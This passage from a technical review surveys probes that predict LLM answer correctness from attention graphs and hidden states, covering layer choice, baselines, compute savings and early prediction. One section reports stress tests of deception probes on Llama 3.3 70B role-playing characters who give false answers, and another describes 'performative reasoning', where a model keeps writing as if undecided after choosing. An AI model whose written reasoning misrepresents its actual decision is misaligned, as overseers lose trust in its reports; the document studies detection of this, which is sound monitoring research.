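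On TriviaQA, using all layers of Llama-3.2-3B together reached 0.832, compared with 0.738 for the best single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best single layer was between layers 14 and 31 on all six datasets, so it was never an early layer.

All the baselines in the study also used attention, so the results do not show whether the eigenvalues add anything beyond hidden states, token confidence or length. The researchers divide by the number of later tokens to make the eigenvalues independent of length, but this only partly works. With perfectly even attention, the eigenvalue of the 50th token is −0.006 in a text of 100 tokens and −0.017 in a text of 1,000. A probe could therefore use the eigenvalues to estimate the answer's length.

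### How far an answer is from its source

Attention graphs can also show how closely an answer follows a source text. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) compute a distance between the prompt, which contains the source, and the response. Responses are labeled by whether the source supports them, not by whether their reasoning is correct.

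The method defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight, so strong attention means a short distance. It sets all distances within the prompt to 0, then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. This set is called a minimum spanning forest. The score is its total length divided by the number of response tokens.

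Suppose token 1 in the three-token example is the prompt and the other two are the response. The distances are 0.5 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3. The shortest solution links token 2 to token 1 and token 3 to token 2, for a total distance of 1.2 and a score of 0.6. In the second version, token 3 attends mostly to itself, so its shortest link is 0.95 and the score rises to 0.725.

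Bazarova and colleagues compute the score for each head and use about 100 labelled examples to pick up to ten heads in which unsupported answers score higher. For Mistral-7B, the average over these heads was clearly better than an output-entropy baseline for questions, but no better for summaries. Its AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, two datasets of questions about a given passage, compared with 0.75 and 0.73 for the baseline. For the longer answers in MS MARCO, it was 0.76, compared with 0.68. On two sets of news summaries, it was 0.66 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 and 0.60.

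Keeping the within-prompt distances lowered the AUROC on CoQA from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the model. With classifiers trained on features from every head, the topological score for Mistral-7B on CoQA reached 0.98, compared with 0.77 for attention entropy.

The method may work because many of the chosen heads were among the model's strongest copying heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of a pattern and help the model repeat what followed. When the response repeats the source, such a head attends strongly to the repeated passage, which makes the link between them short. When there is nothing to copy, the head often attends to the first token of the prompt instead. Strong attention to that token also makes a short link, so the score rises only when this attention is weaker than attention to a copied passage would have been.

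Researchers can identify copying heads without labelled answers. Using only the top four, they still obtained an AUROC of 0.89 on CoQA for Llama-2-7B, but only 0.77 for Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that attention can show whether an answer draws on its source. We can conclude little from it about reasoning, because a valid reasoning step often has to produce something that isn't in the prompt.

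### Free-energy features

The Fiedler value uses one eigenvalue of the symmetric Laplacian and ignores the rest. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, describes the whole set with formulas from physics, treating each eigenvalue as an energy level. The starting point is the partition function,

$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta \lambda_k}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. When $\beta$ is large, only eigenvalues near 0 contribute, so $Z$ roughly counts the clusters of tokens that have hardly any links between them. At $\beta = 10$, $Z$ is 1.03 for the first three-token graph and 1.48 for the second, in which token 3 has nearly split off. When $\beta$ is close to 0, every eigenvalue counts almost equally and $Z$ is close to 3, the number of tokens.

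Khazem derives three features from these terms at each of 20 values of $\beta$: the free energy, $F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z$, an entropy, and a heat capacity that measures the spread of the eigenvalues. A fourth feature, the spectral form factor, describes the spacing between eigenvalues at 30 scales. This gives 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a 32-layer model, and a logistic-regression probe combines them.

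Khazem tested six models on six datasets and reran two older methods on the same answers. The free-energy probe had a mean AUROC of 0.763. The four measures from *Geometry of Reason* reached 0.739, and a probe on Laplacian eigenvalues reached 0.698. The best simple baseline, which used the probability of the whole answer, reached 0.639. The figures for hidden-state methods come from other papers with different set-ups, so they can't be fairly compared with these results.

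The free-energy features added little on the two mathematics datasets. They scored 0.720 on GSM8K and 0.683 on MATH-500, compared with 0.700 and 0.674 for the four older measures. The Laplacian-eigenvalue baseline was a reduced version that used ten eigenvalues per layer, while Binkowski and colleagues had used up to 100 per head.

Free energy also encodes the length of the text almost exactly. At the smallest scale in the study, $\beta = 0.01$, it is approximately $-100 \ln n$ for $n$ tokens, or about −461 for 100 tokens and −530 for 200. Khazem did not include a length baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.763 comes from the shape of the graph.

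The paper's results are also not fully consistent. The ablations give the full set of features a mean AUROC of 0.798, not 0.763, over the same 36 combinations of model and dataset. That difference of 0.035 is larger than the claimed lead of 0.024 over the older measures. Unexpectedly, a probe trained on one model also scored higher on five other models (0.840 on average for MATH-500) than probes trained and tested on the same model (0.683).

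Khazem also proposes a score that needs no trained probe. The eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices tend to be spaced apart, whereas independent random numbers often fall close together. On HaluEval, the eigenvalues for correct answers were spaced more like those of a random matrix, and the eigenvalues for wrong answers were spaced more like independent random numbers. The score measures how much the spacing differs from that of a random matrix, and it had a mean AUROC of 0.71. On GSM8K and MATH-500, however, its direction reversed, so a user would need some labelled answers to know whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong answer.

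For HaluEval answers in Llama-3-8B, the trained probe relied mostly on layers 18 to 26 of 32 and gave almost no weight to the first 12. But on Lean proofs, the first layer separated the groups almost as well as any other. This difference makes sense if the early-layer result on Lean proofs came mainly from differences in how people and language models write.

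## Probing hidden states layer by layer

A hidden-state probe takes a whole vector and learns which parts to use, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between entropy, eigenvalues and other summaries, but still has to choose a layer. The usual evidence on whether an early layer can predict answer quality is a curve of AUROC against depth, made by fitting one probe per layer. The early part of the curve is easy to misread because the choice of token alone can determine how well probes on the first layers perform.

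### Fitting one probe per layer

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones. The simpler of their two probes reads the last token of the prompt, which is a chat template token that comes after the statement. In Qwen2.5, this token is the line break after the header that opens the assistant's turn.

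The last token of the prompt is the same in every example, so the vector that enters the first layer is also the same. A probe at that point cannot tell the examples apart and must score exactly 0.5. Any information about the statement has to reach the token through attention in the layers that follow. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a position vector at the input, so the last token's vector varies with the length of the prompt.

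Averaging over all tokens has the opposite effect. Before the first layer, each token's vector $e(x_t)$ depends only on which token it is, so a linear probe on the average of $T$ tokens computes

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e(x_t)$$

The probe gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores, which makes it a word-count classifier. It can do well whenever good and bad answers use different vocabulary. With the same model and labels, the bottom of the network can therefore look useless or quite informative depending on the choice of token.

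Once the token is settled, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets, and record the chosen hidden state at every layer.
2. At each layer, standardize every entry of the vector, $z = (h - \mu)/s$, using means and standard deviations from the training set only.
3. At each layer, fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, it minimizes

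$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

4. Try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that gives the best AUROC on the validation set.
5. Choose the layer on the validation set too, then score that probe on the test set.
6. Report the test scores of all the other layers as well, with error bars over questions.

Standardizing matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. Without it, an entry that only varies between −0.01 and 0.01 would need a very large weight to have any influence, and the penalty would shrink that weight. Wu and Wei try eight values of $\lambda$, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{3}$.

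Without a penalty, a probe with more inputs than examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) had 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, too few for fixed validation and test sets, so it used nested cross-validation. It also repeated the whole procedure at each layer with 200 random shuffles of the labels.

The number of labels also limits what a depth curve can show. Wu and Wei measure probe error as 1 minus AUROC and find that it falls from 0.5 towards a floor as the number of labels $D$ grows. For their single-token probe on true and false statements in Qwen2.5 models, the share of that distance still left is about

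$$\frac{D_0^{0.61}}{D_0^{0.61} + D^{0.61}}$$

where $D_0$ is the number of labels that covers half the distance. It was 99 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,788 for the one with 0.5 billion. With 400 labels, the formula leaves 30% of the distance for the larger model and 71% for the smaller one. A small model can therefore seem to have no signal at any layer when the probe has simply had too few examples.

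### The earliest near-best layer

The best layer is the wrong thing to look for if the question is whether an early layer can do the job. Depth curves often have a long plateau, where a difference of 0.002 decides which layer comes first and another sample of questions would pick a different one. It is more useful to ask how soon the curve gets close to its maximum. With $A_\ell$ for the AUROC at layer $\ell$ and $m$ for a margin set in advance, the earliest near-best layer is

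$$\ell^*(m) = \min\{\ell : A_\ell \ge \max_k A_k - m\}$$

Suppose layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of a 32-layer model have AUROCs of 0.62, 0.74, 0.800, 0.805 and 0.79. Layer 24 is the best, but the earliest near-best layer is 16 with a margin of 0.01 and 8 with a margin of 0.07. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the curve can therefore make almost any of these layers the earliest near-best one.

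Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 models in *Reading Between the Layers*, using a margin of 0.01. The models had 66 to 581 million parameters, and most were encoders, which read text in both directions and don't generate it. The labels were things like the topic of a news story or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They tested the four decoder-only models on multiple-choice questions. Across 24 combinations of model, dataset and probe type, the best layer was in the first third of the network 45.8% of the time, but an early layer came within 0.01 of the best in all 24.

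The curves were probably almost flat, so this result may be only weak support for early layers. In these combinations, the best layer seems to have beaten the last one by only 0.005 on average, in which case nearly every layer would count as near-best. The probes also read what the paper calls the CLS token, which in an encoder is a special token at the start of the text. If they read the first token in a decoder, they had no access to the question, because that token cannot draw on anything after it. That alone would make the curve flat.

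A margin therefore needs a second number beside it, the share of the above-chance signal that the early layer keeps:

$$r_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - 0.5}{\max_k A_k - 0.5}$$

In the example with five layers, layer 8 keeps 79% of the signal (0.24 of 0.305). If the best AUROC is 0.52, a layer at 0.51 is within the margin but has lost half the signal, and neither layer is useful.

Comparing early layers with the best-scoring layer also introduces a small bias, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. This makes early layers look slightly worse by comparison. To avoid this, researchers can choose both the best layer and the earliest near-best layer on validation data, then bootstrap the difference between them on the test questions.

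### Where the curves peak

The clearest results on final correctness come from *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026). They tested three Qwen3 models on trivia (TriviaQA), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), with 6,473 to 10,000 training examples per dataset. They used 1,000 validation examples to choose the layer. The probe read either the last token before the answer or the second-to-last token of the finished text. The median best layers across the three datasets were as follows.

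| Model | Layers | Best layer before the answer | Best layer after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 (68% of depth) | 19 (68%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 25 (69%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 53 (83%) | 57 (89%) |

None of the medians is close to the first third of the layers. When the results are grouped by dataset instead, the medians range from 58% of depth for trivia before the answer to 89% for medical questions after it. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end of the network, because the medians before the answer are 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end. Each median is based on only three datasets, and one of the nine curves has almost no signal to locate, because the linear probe for the smallest model reached an AUROC of 0.514 on MedQA. The other eight linear probes scored between 0.70 and 0.82.

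Their own method changes what the frozen model computes by inserting a few trainable vectors among the input tokens, usually at the beginning, and training them together with the probe. For Qwen3 32B on trivia, this raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. A linear probe on the ordinary hidden state therefore evidently missed some of what the model could work out about its answer. Ordinary probe scores across layers show where the label is easy to read, so a low score at some layer doesn't prove that the information is missing there.

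In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report much earlier peaks in some models. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict correctness from the hidden state just before the first answer token. The last column below gives the AUROC of a surface baseline, the length-adjusted probability of the whole answer.

| Model | Depth of best layer | Probe before the answer | Output confidence |
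|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 0.481 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0% | 0.631 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59% | 0.658 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 0.603 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 0.630 | 0.752 |

The best layer shows no clear pattern in these results, although Roy and colleagues write that it varies systematically with size and architecture. The two largest models are almost the same size but peak at 25% and 85% of depth. All seven scores are low, and the maximum of a low, noisy curve can fall at almost any layer. Pythia-160M answered only 48 of 500 questions correctly (9.6%). With so few correct answers, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and this model's score was below chance.

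Too few labels may be part of the reason. Each probe was trained on about 400 questions, and Wu and Wei's formula suggests that this is far too few for a small model, although their labels concerned the truth of given statements rather than the model's own answers. Output confidence scored higher than the probe in every row. It has the advantage of being based on the answer, but the Qwen probe reached only 0.671 even at the best of five token positions.

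Roy and colleagues warn that the peak at 0% of depth in Pythia-410M, which they identify as the embedding layer, may be an artefact of how they extracted the hidden states. There is good reason to suspect this, because Pythia applies position information inside attention, so a token's embedding depends only on which token it is. If every prompt ended with the same token, a probe on the embeddings would score 0.5. A real signal at that layer would mean that the prompts ended with different tokens and that the last token alone helped predict whether the answer was right.

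A different possible explanation for GPT-2 Small is that the probe used the length of the question, since the model's best layer is one of the first two and its input vectors include the token's position. A baseline with question length as its only feature would test this.

For most models, Wu and Wei tried only five depths, from 40% of the network to its last layer, and used whichever did best. Their error rates are therefore evidence about middle and late layers, and can't show where the truth signal begins.

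*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does report excellent scores at an early layer. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer yes-or-no factual questions in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as an assistant. They then trained a logistic regression on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, using the hidden state at the token that ends the assistant's turn. This probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.980.

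The probe reads layer 20 of 80, which counts as early by the definition used here, although von Klinski and colleagues describe such layers as in the middle of the network. Five of the ten probes they compared read layers 18 to 22. An early layer can therefore be enough for an easy label. Checking a short statement against a well-known fact may take the model few steps, and the statement is already complete when the probe reads it. Judging whether a long solution contains an error is much harder, and this result doesn't show that layer 20 would be enough for that.

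### What an early layer may be reading

An early-layer probe can predict quality even if the hidden state contains no assessment of quality. The simplest possibility is that the probe detects which words are in the text. Wu and Wei tested 14 public safety datasets with classifiers that saw only counts of words and word pairs. The classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so a first-layer probe could do well on any of these datasets by detecting vocabulary alone.

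To prevent this, Wu and Wei built their own data from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in either the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). The Marine Corps is the right answer for someone else, so the phrase alone doesn't reveal the label. Spelling still gave some answers away. In another pair, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is either "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", and a reader can guess the right one without knowing who he is. A simple classifier given one statement at a time reached 0.85 on this type of fact.

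An early-layer probe may also predict success from the subject of the question, if the model does better on history than on chemistry, for example. Such labels can be readable early in the network. In Batra and colleagues' survey, the best layer for classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, was in the first third of the network in 42.2% of runs.

That figure depended heavily on pooling. For one group of sentence-embedding models on classification tasks, the best layer was early in 91.7% of runs when the probe averaged over tokens, but in only 33.3% when it used only the last token. Even in the earliest layers, an average over tokens includes information about every word in the text, whereas the last token gets information about earlier words only through attention. An early peak with mean pooling is therefore a reason to run a word-count baseline before looking for a deeper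 explanation.

A prompt can also be ambiguous in a way that any competent reader would notice. Jalal-Kamali studied 100 requests with a slightly compromised premise, such as a message with an unkind purpose. Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of them and answered or refused the rest. Jalal-Kamali trained probes at every fourth layer to predict the type of response from the last token of the prompt. The probes don't predict how good the response is, so the result applies to answer quality only by analogy.

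Scores are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each class), and chance is 0.5. The probe scored 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Every layer from 4 upward did better than its shuffled-label runs, which suggests that the 0.63 at layer 0 was within the range expected by chance.

Jalal-Kamali then gave the same prompts to Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had generated none of the responses, and trained the same kind of probe on its hidden states. This probe reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. Much of what the large model's probe could predict was therefore also predictable from the hidden states of an unrelated model given the same prompts.

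At layer 20, a quarter of the way up, the large model's probe scored only 2 percentage points higher than the control, a probe on the small model. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so there is no sign that the hidden state at that layer held anything beyond the ambiguity of the request. The later plateau is about 14 points above the control, which is harder to dismiss, but Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the large model may simply be representing the same prompt in more detail. Another large model would have been a stricter control.

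Real self-assessment would require the hidden state to contain information about the model's own chance of being right that other readers could not infer from the same text. To show this at an early layer, a probe would have to outperform both a word-count classifier and a probe on a different model of similar ability, preferably on several answers to the same question. None of the studies here reports an early-layer probe that passes all of these tests. Kirin's probe at layer 8 did only about 6 percentage points better than its shuffled-label version, which is too weak a result to establish self-assessment.

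### When validation picks an early layer

Choosing the layer on validation data protects against picking one that scored well by chance, but not against flaws that the validation set shares with the training set. Von Klinski and colleagues had this problem with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed in 2025. They chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which was between layers 18 and 34 for most probes but layers 4 and 5 for these two.

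The training data may explain why. The instruction probe learns from true facts placed after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so a shallow layer can tell the two groups apart by detecting the instruction. The self-description probe contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?", which a shallow layer can tell apart because they are different words. If a shallow layer separates such examples perfectly, the rule stops there, even if that layer has little to do with lying.

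von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose layers 22 and 36 for these probes, using a separate role-play dataset, and reported the early layers as controls. They ran five tests, all scored by AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones:

- **Original prompts:** each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so true answers follow the assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's.
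- **Shared prompt:** both answers follow the character's prompt.
- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes the wrong answer.
- **Compliance:** the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction and the correct one breaks it.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
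|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Shared prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The early layers avoided the later layers' mistakes mainly because they detected very little. In all ten comparisons between a shallow and a deeper layer, the shallow layer's AUROC is closer to 0.5, which is chance. For the instruction probe, layer 4 has the higher AUROC in three of the five tests, but a higher score doesn't always mean a stronger signal. On compliance, layer 4 scores 0.520, almost chance, while layer 22 scores 0.170, a strong signal in the wrong direction, because the probe at layer 22 mostly tracks whether an answer obeys instructions.

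Layer 4's best score, 0.645 with the original prompts, can also be explained by the system prompt, which is enough on its own to determine the label in that test. When both answers shared a prompt, the score dropped to 0.472.

Better training data helped more than a change of layer. An older type of probe, adapted to chat, also read layer 20 and had been trained on similar statements, but it scored 0.105 on compliance, while von Klinski and colleagues' probe scored 1.000. The main difference was that the newer probe's training set included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the compliance test with this same problem in mind, which makes the perfect score less surprising. On the shared prompt, the older probe scored 0.885 and the newer one 0.976. A poor result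 at an early layer may therefore come from the training examples rather than the depth, so it is worth improving the examples before giving up on the layer.

### What fewer layers save

A probe at layer 8 of a 32-layer model needs about a quarter of the layer computation and a quarter of the layer weights in memory, because the layers are the same size and the other 24 don't have to run. This saves computation and memory only if nothing else needs the remaining layers.

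Ordinary generation runs all 32 layers anyway, so obtaining the hidden state at layer 24 requires no extra computation. A probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, compared with about 14 billion per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. An operator who monitors answers as the model writes them should therefore use whichever layer predicts best. Storing one layer instead of all 32 saves a lot of disk space, but the saving is the same for a late layer as for an early one.

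Probing at an early layer saves a little more compute when the probe screens questions before the model answers them. Suppose a 32-layer model gets a 100-token question, a typical answer has 1,000 tokens, and one token's pass through all the layers counts as one unit of compute. Answering takes about 1,100 units, while rejecting the question takes 25 units after layer 8 or 75 after layer 24. The earlier probe saves 50 units, less than 5% of the compute for an answer, and only on the questions it rejects. If it is slightly less accurate, it could easily waste more than that by letting through questions that the model then gets wrong.

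Using early layers makes more sense when the model only reads text. For example, a laboratory could filter a million stored solutions or rank another model's answers, and stopping at layer 8 would take a third as much compute as stopping at layer 24. Batra and colleagues make this case for encoders, which only turn text into a vector. Their method for choosing a layer without labels picked one in the first fifth of the network in 22% of encoder tests. In those tests, the chosen layer scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher than the last layer. Cutting a 12-layer encoder after layer 2 would reduce the compute needed to run it roughly fivefold. For decoder-only models, however, the same method improved on the last layer by only 0.11 points.

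Using a smaller model also saves computation and may be the better option. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, running the large model up to layer 20 used about 17 billion parameters and gave an accuracy of 0.74, while the small model used just over 1 billion and gave 0.72.

Wu and Wei's results give a rough estimate of when probing an early layer of a large model is better than probing a smaller model. For their single-token probe on true and false statements, each doubling of a Qwen2.5 model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.82. Using a model a quarter of the size therefore multiplies the error by $1/0.82^2$, or about 1.5. Running that smaller model takes about as much compute as running the first quarter of the large model's layers, so an early layer at that depth is the better choice only if its error is less than 1.5 times that of the large model's best layer. If the best layer has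 an AUROC of 0.90, the early one needs more than 0.85. Across the five model families in the study, the multiplier ranged from about 1.1 to 1.9, and it could be different for answer quality.

The lost accuracy matters least when a later probe can decide the texts the early probe is unsure about. Suppose the early probe accepts or rejects the 80% of texts on which it is most confident, and the other 20% continue to the final layer for a second probe. The average computation is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.40 of a full pass. The quality of the decisions depends on how often the early probe is wrong when it is confident. AUROC doesn't measure this, so the operator would have to check it separately on held-out answers.

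## Predicting quality before the answer is written

An operator who can predict answer quality early in the text can stop the model or send the question to a stronger one. Researchers have tried to predict it after the model has read the question, after its first few reasoning tokens, and each time it reaches an intermediate answer. Most of their probes use middle or late layers, so the results measure how well quality can be predicted from early text, not from early layers.

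### Reading the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe compares two averages, $\mu_+$ for questions the model answered correctly and $\mu_-$ for the rest, and scores a new question by its position along the line between them:

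$$s(h) = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\right) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The layer for each model was chosen using 10,000 trivia questions. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained only on trivia, including their results on GSM8K and on a dataset of questions about which country a city is in.

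| Model | Layers | Best layer | Trivia | Cities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 76 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 22 | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 18 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.578 |

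The probe's trivia scores are less impressive when compared with those of classifiers given only the question, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. Logistic regression outperformed the probe for five of the six models, and decision trees outperformed it for all six, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.90.

The results on cities are better evidence that the hidden states are useful. The logistic regression reached only 0.66 to 0.71 there, well below the probe in every case. It had presumably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, which helps little with cities, while the probe had learned something that applied to both.

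The probe may be detecting something close to ordinary confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions had the lowest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted those replies as wrong. Part of the probe's success therefore comes from predicting when a model will decline to answer, which may be easier than predicting when it will make a mistake.

A probe that uses only the question can estimate how often the model will succeed, which helps in choosing a model, but it cannot distinguish good attempts at the same question from bad ones.

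### Mathematics and reasoning effort

When the researchers trained the probe on GSM8K itself, its accuracy rose from near chance (about 50%) to between 65% and 67%. Hidden states therefore contain some information about success in mathematics, and some of the earlier failure came from using a direction learned on trivia.

The labels may also be unusual. The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 36%. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a model from the same family with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 69%. The prompts in the first study probably led the models to answer with little or no written working. If so, the labels show which problems a model can solve without reasoning at length.

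Early layers sometimes scored highest on GSM8K, but this is weak evidence in their favor because the researchers selected the best layers by their GSM8K scores, and scores stayed fairly close to chance across layers. With the trivia-trained probe, the best layer was layer 2 of 36 for Ministral 8B (0.637) and layer 12 of 64 for the distilled Qwen model (0.642).

Probes trained on mathematics do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* probed the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and used validation data to choose the layer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH (layer 21) and 0.77 on GSM8K (layer 20). A TF-IDF baseline reached 0.76 and 0.57, and a baseline using only question length reached 0.68 and 0.59. For GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, the best layers for MATH were 15 to 17.

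GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. As the setting went from low to high, the share of MATH problems it solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's average AUROC over three datasets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The paper concludes that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. That is plausible, since a model that reasons longer has more chances to recover from a bad start or to go wrong after a good one.

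The average exaggerates the effect, however. The AUROC hardly changed on MATH (from 0.848 to 0.855) and fell from 0.767 to 0.680 on GSM8K. The largest drop, from 0.731 to 0.375, was on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students. This dataset accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average, but the model solved 28 of the problems at the high setting, so the 0.375 depends on two wrong answers. A test on 2,975 problems from the AMC, an easier competition, is more reliable and shows a real but smaller decline, from 0.793 to 0.691.

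The paper also uses the probes to choose between models. For each question, a router picks the model with the highest value of $\hat{p} - \lambda c$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance of success, $c$ is the model's relative cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the router matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting (92%) at about 70% lower cost.

Sending every question to the same model at the medium setting is simpler and nearly as accurate. It gave 91.4% accuracy at a cost of \$11.78, while one version of the probe-based router gave 92.1% for \$12.56. The probes may be more useful when a question set mixes very easy and very hard problems.

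### The first reasoning tokens

Once the model starts to write, its hidden states can reflect how the attempt has begun as well as the question. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* tests this with 1,500 problems from MATH, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B attempted them with its reasoning mode on. The probe was a logistic regression that used hidden states from only the last layer, averaged over the last four tokens of each prefix and compressed to at most 128 numbers.

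After four reasoning tokens, the AUROC was 0.84. Using equal numbers of easy and hard problems does not remove the effect of difficulty on this score. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would reach an AUROC of 0.77.

The scores within each group are more informative. After four tokens, they were 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. After 32, they were 0.84 and 0.76. The probe therefore detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard, although problems in the same group still differ in topic and level.

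The token limit is a bigger concern. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished when they reached that limit. The reported success rates imply about 620 wrong answers. If the grader marked every unfinished trace as wrong, roughly nine in ten "wrong" labels show only that the model ran out of tokens. In that case, the probe may have learned to recognize problems that need long solutions.

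The study's baseline cannot rule this out. It combined next-token entropy with prefix length and reached at most 0.59. But prefix length is nearly the same for every trace at a given point, so it contains almost no information about how long the full solution will be.

The paper attributes the fall in pooled AUROC at longer prefixes to a change in the mix of problems. Easy problems finish early, so the later prefixes come mostly from hard ones. Within each group, the probe's accuracy stays roughly constant, so the fall is not good evidence that the signal fades as the model reasons.

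None of these scores compares attempts at the same problem. When Bulut made that comparison for a similar four-token probe, the probe's performance fell to chance. Kirin's 48-token probe retained some signal among attempts at the same question, but the signal was clear only on logic puzzles.

### Predicting the choice or its correctness

Some early predictions are much more accurate because they have an easier target. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) predicts which answer a model will choose, right or wrong. It tests five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One probe per layer reads the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins.

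The best layer's AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about sports, social norms and anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests the models often worked out those answers while writing. Cox and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the test questions, so these figures are slightly too high.

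Results for Qwen 2.5 7B show the difference between predicting a model's answer and predicting whether that answer is correct. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the model's yes-or-no answer with an AUROC of 1.000, yet 13% of the answers were wrong, and the probe did not indicate which ones. If the model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, a probe can predict a wrong answer as easily as a correct one.

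Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict the same target throughout the reasoning trace. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial text and was asked to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 would choose. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the probes were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini usually could not give a prediction until much later. On GPQA, a harder science benchmark, both improved gradually and at a similar rate.

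They call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. The size of the gap depends partly on Gemini's instructions, which were not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference. A text reader allowed to solve the questions might have guessed many of DeepSeek-R1's choices on MMLU from the start.

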